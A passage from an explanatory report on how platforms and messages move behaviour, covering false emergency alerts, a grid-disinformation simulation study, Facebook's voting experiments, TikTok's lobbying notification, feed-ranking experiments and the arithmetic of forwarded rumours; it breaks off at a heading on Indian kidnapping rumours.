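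Mainzer called the phone alert "a tool of absolute last resort" and said he did not intend to use it again. His list of improvements after the heat wave includes more automated ways to reduce demand before an emergency. This makes sense for a grid operator because automation is more dependable than an alert and doesn't wear out the public's patience. But it also lets whoever controls the thermostat software change electricity use without persuading anyone.

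### False alerts

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which said that it was not a drill. That April, after an investigation, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US communications, reported that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recorded message to the staff on duty. The recording included the word "exercise", but it also included the phrase "this is not a drill", which violated the agency's procedures.

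The officer who sent the alert said he believed the attack was real. He selected the live alert and clicked to confirm it. The software used the same confirmation prompt for tests and real alerts, and it let him send the message without a second person's approval. The Commission blamed human error and inadequate safeguards.

The agency had no plan for withdrawing a false alert. It posted a denial on social media after about 13 minutes, but phones did not receive a correction until 38 minutes after the warning. Meanwhile, people hid in bathtubs and called relatives to say goodbye, and a widely shared video showed children climbing down into a storm drain. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later studied tweets about the event and found that before the correction, many people were trying to find out whether the threat was real or passing the warning on. Afterward,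 many criticized the authorities and said they hadn't known what to do.

We can't tell from such accounts what share of the population took shelter. Most people in Hawaii had good reason to stop what they were doing, so a far larger share of people probably responded there than in California. But we shouldn't expect a false message about something less frightening to have the same effect.

The false alert in Brazil came from Google, whose Android system detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in phones. The system warns people nearby automatically because shaking can arrive within seconds. Early on February 14, 2025, it woke people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro with a warning of an earthquake off the coast, but Brazilian seismologists had recorded none. Google apologized and switched the system off in Brazil while it investigated.

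Press reports describe frightened people getting up and going online to ask what had happened. These anecdotes aren't enough to estimate a response rate, but the event shows that a private operator can send an emergency warning to phones in several cities with no government involved. Companies can also use less intrusive notifications to ask people to act, as TikTok has done in US politics.

### Fake electricity discounts

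California's alert asked people to use less power. Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020), in *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, studied the opposite case, in which an attacker sends fake discount offers to get people to use more power when demand is highest. They surveyed people about how they would respond and put the answers into a computer model, but did not send any such messages to the public.

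The survey covered 5,124 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw a discount notification and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message to friends. The researchers converted these ratings into probabilities and simulated one round of forwarding. Depending on the assumptions, between 3.2% and 26.8% of the simulated population followed the message. A separate model of Greater London's electricity network estimated how many people would lose power if the extra demand overloaded the lines.

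In the scenario the paper highlights, the blackout affected from 5.6% to 100% of residents. The result depends mainly on the grid being heavily loaded, with no line able to carry more than 10% above its normal peak. In one simulation with that limit, 35.4% of consumers lost power. The share fell to 5.9% with 15% spare capacity and to 1.4% with 20%. The result is therefore a warning about grids already close to their limits, and it doesn't show how often London's grid is in that state.

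The survey answers are the weakest part of the estimate. Participants were paid to look at the message, whereas many real recipients would miss it or be away from home. Saying yes in a survey is easier than changing evening plans, and people may forget. Some real recipients would also check whether the offer was genuine.

Raman and colleagues try to correct for this problem. Their simplest conversion turns a rating of 5 out of 10 into a 50% chance of acting. A more cautious one cubes that probability, giving 0.5³ = 12.5%. They argue that people who report greater willingness are at least more likely to act. That is reasonable, but it only ranks people, and the size of a blackout depends on how many act. They also point out that more people could act than in their simulations if people shared the message with hundreds of followers on social media.

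After California sent a real alert, about 3% of households raised their thermostats above 78°F, which is near the bottom of the simulated range. This is only a rough comparison because a discount gives people a financial reason to act and the California figure leaves out smaller changes. A field trial with real discounts, offered when the grid had plenty of spare capacity, would give a much better estimate without putting anyone's power at risk.

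## Can a platform get its users to vote or to call their representatives?

The study of fake electricity discounts had to rely on what people said they would do. Voting is easier to study because US states keep public records of who voted, though not whom they voted for. In 2010 and 2012, researchers working with Facebook used these records to test whether a message on the site got people to vote.

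### Facebook's 2010 experiment

The first trial took place on November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, and included all 61 million adults in the country who opened Facebook that day. They did not know they were taking part, according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*. Facebook randomly assigned them to three groups, which Bond, Fariss and colleagues describe in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*.

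About 60 million people, or 98%, got the "social message". This was a box at the top of the News Feed, the page of friends' posts that users see when they log in. The box encouraged them to vote and contained a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked the button and photos of up to six friends who had. Another 611,044 people got the "informational message", which was the same box without the photos of friends. The remaining 613,096 were the control group and saw no box.

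The friends' photos made people more likely to click the button. In the social group, 20.04% clicked it, compared with 17.96% in the informational group. This result is very secure. *Using Exposure Mappings as Side Information in Experiments with Interference* (2018) reanalyzes the clicks without assuming anything about how users affect one another, and still puts the difference at 2.06 to 2.26 percentage points.

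Clicks are an unreliable measure of who voted, though. Bond (2013), in *Essays in American Political Behavior*, compares the clicks with voting records for about 6.4 million users. According to the records, about half of those who voted never clicked, and 13% of those who clicked had not voted.

To link users to those records, the researchers obtained voter files from 13 states and matched them by first name, last name and date of birth. Facebook wanted a method that would not reveal how any particular user had behaved. So, as Jones, Bond and colleagues (2013) describe in *Yahtzee*, the researchers sorted everyone in a state's file into random groups of about five and gave Facebook only the number of voters in each group. Facebook sorted its users by the same rule and assigned each of them their group's number. One number reveals very little about any one person, but after dozens of rounds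 with new groups, people who voted have higher numbers on average than people who didn't.

The method matched 6.3 million users and classified about 95% of them correctly. Its errors should be equally common in all three groups, so they would make a real difference in turnout look slightly smaller but would not create a false one.

Among matched users, turnout was 0.39 points higher in the social group than in the control group. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the data are compatible with a true effect from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The range is wide for such a large experiment because precision depends mostly on the smallest group, and only about 63,000 of the matched users would have been in the control group. If Facebook had divided its users equally among the three groups, the standard error would have been about 0.05 points.

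Turnout in the informational group was the same as in the control group. Bond and colleagues conclude that this raises doubts about appeals that contain only information. But the standard error was 0.28 points, so the informational message could have raised or lowered turnout by half a point. The direct comparison between the two messages is better evidence that friends matter, because turnout was again 0.39 points higher with the social message.

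### From 0.39 points to 60,000 votes

Multiplying 0.39 percentage points by the 60 million people who got the social message gives about 234,000 extra votes. Bond and colleagues report only about 60,000 because of how they treated users without a matching voter record.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, spell out the calculation for the 2012 follow-up and write that they used the same method for 2010. They multiply the effect by the number of people who got the message and matched a voter record. Then they divide by 0.40, because the 13 states have about 40% of the country's registered voters. With the 2010 numbers, this gives:

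**0.0039 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 60,000**

The formula includes no extra votes from users whom the researchers could not match, even in the 13 states, though these users far outnumbered those who were matched. This is probably too cautious. Many unmatched users were not registered, and in most states it was too late to register that day. But others were registered voters who used a nickname on Facebook or had a typing error in their records, and there is no obvious reason the message would not have affected them. If the effect was 0.39 points, the message probably produced between 60,000 and 234,000 direct votes.

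The effect itself is just as uncertain. Putting 0.06 and 0.72 points into the same formula gives roughly 9,000 and 110,000 votes.

### Why close friends matter

Bond and colleagues attribute a further 280,000 votes to people whose friends got the message. They compared users whose friend was in the social group with users whose friend was in the control group.

The researchers ranked friendships by how often the two users interacted on the site, and counted the top fifth as close. The average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others. Each close friend who got the social message raised a user's probability of voting by 0.224 percentage points, while other friends had no detectable effect. All of the indirect votes therefore came from about 7% of friendships. A survey in which users named their closest friends supported the ranking.

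The combined effect of a user's close friends was 1.8 percentage points, which works out to about 280,000 votes (0.018 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40). To see what chance alone could produce, the researchers repeatedly reshuffled which users had received which message and recalculated the effect. In 95% of these simulations, it fell between −1.3 and 1.2 points. The real result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but chance could easily have shifted the estimate by well over 100,000 votes in either direction.

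The effect on friends is also surprisingly large. A message to one close friend apparently raised a person's turnout more than half as much as getting the message themselves. The few people whom the message persuaded to vote were probably not the only ones who influenced their friends. The message also gave people an easy way to tell their friends that they had voted, and 20% of the social group used it. Many of them would have voted anyway, but their announcement could still have reminded a friend to vote. Some of the influence probably happened offline too, since close friends are more likely to meet or talk on the day.

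A British phone experiment also suggests that encouraging one person to vote can make others more likely to vote. In 2012 Foos and de Rooij randomly chose two-voter households in Birmingham to get a call encouraging one of the two to vote in a local police election. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) reanalyzes the data and estimates that the call raised turnout by about 7 percentage points among the people it reached, and by about 10 among housemates who got no call. People who live together are closer than most Facebook friends, so we shouldn't expect effects this large online, but the result makes a large indirect effect there more plausible.

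### Did the 2012 follow-up confirm the result?

Facebook repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election, testing two kinds of message separately. The first was a banner at the top of the News Feed with a reminder, a polling-place link, a button and the names of up to four friends who had reported voting. The second was ordinary posts, lower in the feed, saying that particular friends had voted. About 96% of users were eligible for both, 2% for the banner only, 1% for the posts only, and 1% for neither.

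Some users in the banner group also got a push notification, which brought people to Facebook who would not otherwise have logged in that day. The people who logged in were therefore no longer comparable across groups, so Jones and colleagues analyzed all 15.1 million users who matched a voter record. Including the about five million who never logged in, most of whom could not have seen anything, makes the measured effect smaller.

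| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Congressional | Presidential |
| Users matched to voter records | 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Range compatible with the data | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.03 to 0.44 |
| Effect per close friend | 0.22 points | 0.10 points |
| Estimated direct votes | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated indirect votes | 280,000 | 180,000 |

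In 2012, turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both treatments and 73.91% among those assigned to neither, a difference of 0.17 points that could easily be due to chance. The estimate rose to 0.24 points and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010. This is a standard way to reduce noise, because past voting predicts future voting well and the 2012 message could not have changed who voted in 2010. But a result is less convincing when it depends on such an adjustment.

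Adjusting for the people who never logged in raises the 2012 effect to about 0.35 percentage points, close to the 2010 figure. A rough average of the two, weighted by their precision, is 0.37 points, with a range of about 0.14 to 0.59. The follow-up therefore supports the main result that a prompt of this kind very likely gets a few more people per thousand to vote. Three of its five authors had worked on the first experiment, so it was not an independent confirmation. It also did not test a message that left out friends, so the null result for the informational message comes only from the 2010 experiment.

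The effect on friends replicated less well. Having a close friend in the banner group raised turnout by 0.10 points, less than half the 2010 estimate, even though Jones and colleagues used a stricter definition of "close". Having a close friend who was eligible for the posts made no detectable difference. Users had five close friends on average, so the banner's indirect effect adds up to 0.5 points, twice the direct effect of everything Facebook showed a user about the election. That estimate may be too high. If it is right, much of the influence must have traveled through conversations or other contact between friends.

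Facebook showed the message to almost everyone, whatever their politics, so neither experiment tested whether a platform could swing a close election by reminding only one side's supporters to vote.

### How this compares with canvassing

Knocking on doors is far more effective per person. SciTechDaily puts the typical gain in turnout at about 8 points from canvassing and 1 point or less from email campaigns. In *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues note that two decades of field experiments have found that impersonal appeals do little. In their own study, they found that texts from friends did much better.

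If each conversation with a canvasser raises turnout by 8 percentage points, canvassers would have to reach 750,000 people to produce 60,000 votes. At ten conversations an hour, that would take 75,000 hours. Facebook produced that many votes in a day by showing users a message. The comparison is a little unfair to Facebook, because its average effect includes people who had already voted by mail and people who logged in after the polls closed.

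Reaching many people is not enough to get them to vote, though. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an $8.9 million program of social media ads against Donald Trump in five closely contested states. The ads ran for eight months before the 2020 election and, on average, did not change turnout. They were meant to change people's choice of candidate rather than to get them to the polls, which may partly explain this. They also came from a campaign, while Facebook's message showed the names and faces of people's friends.

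### TikTok's calls to Congress

On March 5, 2024, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would bar TikTok from US app stores unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it. On March 7, TikTok asked its users to fight the bill.

Some TikTok users got a push notification that began "Take action", according to CBS News' *TikTok told users to contact their representatives*. It opened a page warning that the government was about to take away the free-speech rights of 170 million Americans, TikTok's US audience. Users who pressed "Call Now" and entered their zip code got a direct link to call their representative. This removed most of the work of contacting Congress, since many people don't know who represents them or what number to call.

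Users and TikTok disagreed about whether calling was optional. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* (2024) relays reports that users could get past the page only by calling or restarting the app, while TikTok said that people could close it by tapping an X or swiping. Representative Dusty Johnson's office heard from callers who believed they had to call before they could use the app, according to Complete Music Update (2024). Some callers were therefore probably trying to get back to watching videos.

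The campaign succeeded in generating calls. Aides told the Washington Post that House offices received hundreds of calls each, at times as many as 20 a minute, and that some offices temporarily shut off their phones. The office of Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, counted more than 900, according to a BBC report republished by The Financial Gazette. Other offices got far fewer. Some told Semafor they had received as many as 50.

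By these numbers, the response rate was tiny. Dividing 170 million users by the 435 House districts gives about 390,000 users per district, so 900 calls would be a rate of about 0.23%, and 50 calls would be 0.013%. The true rate among people who saw the message was probably higher, since TikTok may not have sent it to everyone and some callers could not get through. But a congressional office has only a few people to answer the phone, so a small number of callers caused a large disruption, as with the taxis in Moscow. At two minutes each, 900 calls would keep one staff member busy for 30 hours.

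The campaign failed to stop the bill. Later that Thursday, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 50 votes to 0. TikTok sent users a second appeal on Friday. The following Wednesday, the full House passed the bill by 352 to 65, with large majorities of both parties in favor, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, March 13th, 2024* (2024). In the Senate, Thom Tillis's office received around 1,000 calls about TikTok in the weeks after the House vote, some of them threats, Fortune (2024) reported. The bill later became law.

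Supporters of the bill said the calls had helped their case. Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of its sponsors, told CBS News that children had called his colleagues' offices and asked, "What is a congressman?" He argued that this was why a foreign adversary should not control such an app. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also cited TikTok's ability to mobilize its users as a reason to pass the bill (*Chairman McCaul Issues Statement on Bill Addressing Critical TikTok Threat*). In May the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), a panel on competition with China, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether the message had deceived users or illegally collected information from children. TikTok maintained that it had aimed the message only at adults.

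The evidence that the campaign backfired is weak. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn had both sponsored the bill before the first call came in, and McCaul's committee had approved an earlier TikTok ban in 2023. The bill also had support from both parties and help from the White House, so it might have passed just as easily without the calls. The calls may even have caused some of the 65 votes against it. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare the votes of similar members whose offices received very different numbers of calls for reasons unrelated to the members' views. TikTok could have made this possible by sending the notification to a random selection of districts.

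Influencing a legislature is harder than raising turnout. When Facebook persuaded someone to vote, the vote counted whether or not anyone knew why that person had cast it. A call to Congress matters only if it changes a legislator's mind, and the legislator can see which company organized the call and what that company wants. TikTok's users also had only a few hours to call before the committee voted.

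Such campaigns can work. In January 2012, websites protested the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill, by blacking out their pages and urging visitors to call Congress. Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* calls the protest one of the most effective advocacy campaigns in history, and credits weeks of planning and a clear explanation of what was wrong with the bill. Techdirt is not a neutral source, since it opposed the bill. The protest was also harder to dismiss as one company protecting itself because many different sites took part.

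Uber tried a more misleading approach in 2015, when New York City was considering a cap on the number of ride-hailing drivers. The company added a fake display to its app showing how much longer riders would supposedly wait if the cap became law, and urged them to email the mayor and the city council (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *TikTok floods Congress with complaints over a potential ban*). Facebook, Google and Netflix have also used their apps to recruit users for lobbying, according to Platformer.

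## Does reordering a feed change political opinions?

Experiments that reordered users' feeds on X shifted some political attitudes by a few points, but larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no detectable change. Most users have no way of noticing when a platform reorders their feed. Unlike Facebook's voting message, TikTok's notification and Uber's fake display, the change doesn't openly ask them to do anything.

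### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that when a user opens the feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from accounts the user doesn't follow. Machine-learning models then predict how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise react to each post. The software turns these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts first. It also filters out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes in advertisements.

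The score is a weighted sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the weights that X published in 2023 as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Leaving out other reactions, such as clicks on the author's profile, the formula is:

**score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like)**

Here P is the predicted probability of each reaction. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply has a weight of only 5. The table shows how that cut alone would affect three invented posts in one user's feed.

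| Post | P(reply) | P(repost) | P(like) | Score if a reply counts 13.5 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political provocation | 4% | 1% | 4% | 0.57 (first) | 0.23 (third) |
| Friend's holiday photo | 2% | 0% | 40% | 0.47 (second) | 0.30 (first) |
| News report | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.34 (third) | 0.25 (second) |

The provocation scores 0.04 × 13.5 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.57 with the old weight and comes first, because it is the post most likely to start an argument. It comes last with the new weight, although the posts and the user's habits are the same.

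The weights are easy to change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that Twitter adjusted them so often that it stored them separately from the code. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the code how X ranks posts on a given day. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code depends on something X has not released. Ranking and filtering are among the hardest parts to inspect, especially since X added its Grok language model to the system in 2025.

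Reordering a feed doesn't necessarily change the mix of content users see. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated how posts about the 2024 US election would spread. Changing the algorithm's weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts that linked to unreliable websites, and sometimes increased it. A new rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better in the simulation. So even someone who can change the weights may find it hard to predict what users will see, let alone what they will think.

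### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let its users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

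About three quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and the rest were using the chronological feed. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

| | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Switched to algorithmic (580) | Stayed algorithmic (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
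| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative. Users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

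These estimates are imprecise. The data are compatible with a true effect of anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points on priorities and from 0.8 to 10.2 points on the Trump investigations. Among 580 people, 5.5 points is about 32 people. With so many survey questions, a few differences of this size could also arise by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on shifted the index by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average). If the algorithm had no effect, a shift at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand.

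The algorithm did not change which party people identified with. It also had no detectable effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely changed, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, even though three times as many people took part in that comparison.

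Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that people keep following the accounts the algorithm has shown them. In their data, 17.1% of the posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with 14.6% in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organizations. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so someone who switches the algorithm off after years of using it still sees many of the activists it recommended and has little reason to change their mind.

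The table offers some further support. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along, as we would expect if the algorithm moves new users to a certain point and then keeps them there. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it themselves, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

The asymmetry might also arise because people who turn down a default respond differently to new content. The people who had done so were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Returning the 580 people to the chronological feed and surveying them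 a few months later could have shown whether the new opinions lasted.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, including which strangers appear in it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how prominent one kind of post was. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. The team had no access to X's servers, so participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' own server, which returned it in a new order about three seconds later.

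A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. In each trial, they left every feed unchanged for three days, then changed all but the control group's feeds for seven. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which increased the number people saw by 23%.

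The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

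The two effects are about the same size, even though one trial changed people's exposure far more than the other. Perhaps adding a hostile post has more influence than removing one, since people can't react to a post they don't see. The similarity could also be chance, as the uncertainty is large. The first trial's data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.11 degrees to three years of change in US public opinion, which implies that Americans' feelings toward the other party have been cooling by about 0.7 degrees a year. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the equivalent could be anything from about three months to almost six years. The comparison conveys only the size of the shift and doesn't mean that one week with a different feed can undo the causes of three years of growing hostility.

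Nobody knows how long the change lasted, because the researchers did not survey participants again. Some effects were probably brief. During the experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in short surveys within the feed, but the final survey showed no significant difference in emotions. The participants were also atypical, because they used X on a computer, identified with one of the two main parties and already saw a fair amount of political content.

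A larger experiment tested whether such an effect persists while the reordering continues. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. They compared five ranking methods with the platforms' own. One method moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from a range of reliable sources.

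On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler toward their own side. The effect is very small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and the polarization result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. All five methods showed a reduction, but they were compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have affected every comparison.

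Still, the result is close to that of the ten-day experiment, and it suggests that small effects on feelings toward the other party can persist while the new ranking stays in place. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because their extension did not work on phones and because people who post for a living might write differently if the ranking rewarded different posts. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered users can't test it.

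### Why did Meta's experiments find no change?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023).

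The switch substantially changed what people saw and how much time they spent on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Of two related experiments on Facebook, one removed reshared posts and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on attitudes.

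Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, said the company "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, although he called the studies rigorous. The academics had the final say over what they published. More importantly, Gauthier and colleagues, who had no help from X, also found that switching an algorithm off made no difference.

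That agreement is the main reason to think prior exposure matters. The people in Meta's experiment were using algorithmic feeds before it began, just like the X users whose opinions didn't change. Results for people who quit a platform entirely also fit this explanation. Quitting removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization.

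But prior exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the people whose feeds Piccardi and colleagues reordered were already using X's algorithm, and their feelings still changed within days. This may be because the extension pushed hostile posts down no matter who wrote them, whereas a chronological feed keeps showing posts from every activist the user follows. Facebook's chronological feed also showed less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and these changes may have offset each other.

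Differences between platforms probably matter too. In the ten-day experiment on X, about 32% of the posts that participants saw were about politics or social issues. Iyer reports that posts linking to political news made up about 3.9% of what US adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. The X figure is high partly because the researchers chose people who saw political posts, and the Facebook figure leaves out political posts without links. Even so, a change in ranking can affect much less political material on Facebook. The six-month experiment doesn't show whether the platform matters, because it changed each participant's feeds on all three platforms at once. Differences between platforms also can't explain why switching off the algorithm on X had no effect.

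The timing of the experiments seems less important. Both reordering experiments took place during the 2024 presidential campaign and found effects, which weakens the explanation that Facebook had little to add in 2020 because people hear about politics from many other sources in the last weeks of a campaign. Timing could still matter in other ways. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed month by month and found that it increased engagement in about a third of the months. This result concerns engagement rather than opinion, but it is a reason not to generalize from a single season. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment on the same platform a few years apart.

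The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Neither Meta's chronological feed nor X's algorithm changed affective polarization. X's algorithm did change opinions about the news, such as the Trump investigations, which Gauthier and colleagues suspect are less fixed than feelings about parties. We don't know whether a similar question about a recent event would have shown a change on Facebook. Feelings about parties can change too, as they did when researchers specifically targeted hostile posts.

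Some of Meta's null results may also reflect effects that were too small to detect. Before any statistical adjustment, a simple comparison of two equal groups totaling 23,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.026 standard deviations in either direction. Meta's researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found. But they would almost certainly have detected an effect on the attitudes they measured if it were as large as the shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X.

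Prior exposure therefore explains why switching an algorithm off has so little effect, but no one knows how much effect switching one on would have outside X. A good test would assign new Facebook users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed from their first day, but only Meta could run it.

### From opinions to conduct

All the shifts in this section are changes in survey answers. Someone who has come to see the Trump investigations as unacceptable may still vote as before. Gauthier and colleagues did observe people following new accounts, but that is an action on the platform. In the ten-day experiment, reordering the feed had no significant effect even on how often people liked or reposted. The six-month experiment found no effect on support for partisan violence, which is also an attitude rather than a behavior.

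Meta's experiments also measured political participation. Facebook users with a chronological feed were less likely to like a political post or mention a candidate, but their participation in politics and self-reported turnout did not change, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. Another experiment in the series, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads from people's feeds for the six weeks before the election and found no detectable effect on turnout or campaign contributions.

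Facebook slightly raised turnout by showing people a message that asked them to do one specific thing, vote. A ranking formula only selects from posts that others have written. It doesn't ask readers to do anything, and it can't answer their objections as a chatbot can.

Any effect on behavior is therefore likely to be smaller than the effect on opinion. Suppose a platform switches on an algorithm for a million people who have never used one, and 5.5% of them, or 55,000, change their minds about a political issue. If one in 50 of those people then votes differently, 1,100 votes change. The one-in-50 figure is invented, because none of these experiments measured how often people whose opinions were changed by a feed also changed their votes.

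## Can messages passed between users lead to violence, protest or a bank run?

Messages between users have played a part in all three, though it is much harder to say how many of the killings, protests or withdrawals would have happened anyway. On a messaging app, users rather than a ranking formula decide how far a message travels, by forwarding or ignoring it, and a message started by a few people can reach millions.

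### When does a forwarded message die out?

Like other behavior that people pass on, forwarding grows if each person who forwards a message leads, on average, more than one other person to forward it, and dies out if the average is below one.

| Round | People forwarding, average 1.5 | People forwarding, average 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 800 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 640 |
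| 3 | 3,375 | 512 |
| 4 | 5,063 | 410 |
| 5 | 7,594 | 328 |
| Total | 20,781 | 3,689 |

If 1,000 people forward a rumor, and each forwarder leads an average of 1.5 more people to forward it, the fifth round has about 7,600 forwarders. That is 23 times as many as with an average of 0.8, though 1.5 is less than twice 0.8. At 0.8, the total number of forwarders can never exceed 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5,000, however long the rumor circulates.

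A cap on forwarding can make a growing rumor die out. Suppose each chat contains ten people who are new to the rumor, and 2% of them forward it, so each chat produces 0.2 new forwarders. Half of the forwarders send the rumor to three chats and the other half to twelve, an average of 7.5. Each forwarder then produces 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 new ones, and the rumor grows. If the app limits forwarding to five chats, the first half still send it to three, but the second half can send it to only five. The average falls to four chats, and each forwarder produces 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new ones. The rumor dies out, even though people find it just as convincing.

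The same cap would not stop a more alarming rumor. If 5% of readers forward it, each chat produces 0.5 new forwarders, and the cap lowers the average number of new forwarders per sender from 3.75 to 2. The rumor still doubles every round, but it takes about ten rounds to grow a thousandfold instead of about five, which gives the police or fact-checkers more time. A cap of one chat would stop it by lowering the average to 0.5.

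Users can also get around a cap on the number of chats per forward by forwarding the message again. If the heavy forwarders in the first example send the rumor to five chats and then to five more, the average rises back to 1.3.

De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, using an epidemic model and data from WhatsApp in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In their simulations, forwarding limits could delay misinformation considerably but could not stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups.

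### Child-kidnapping rumors in India

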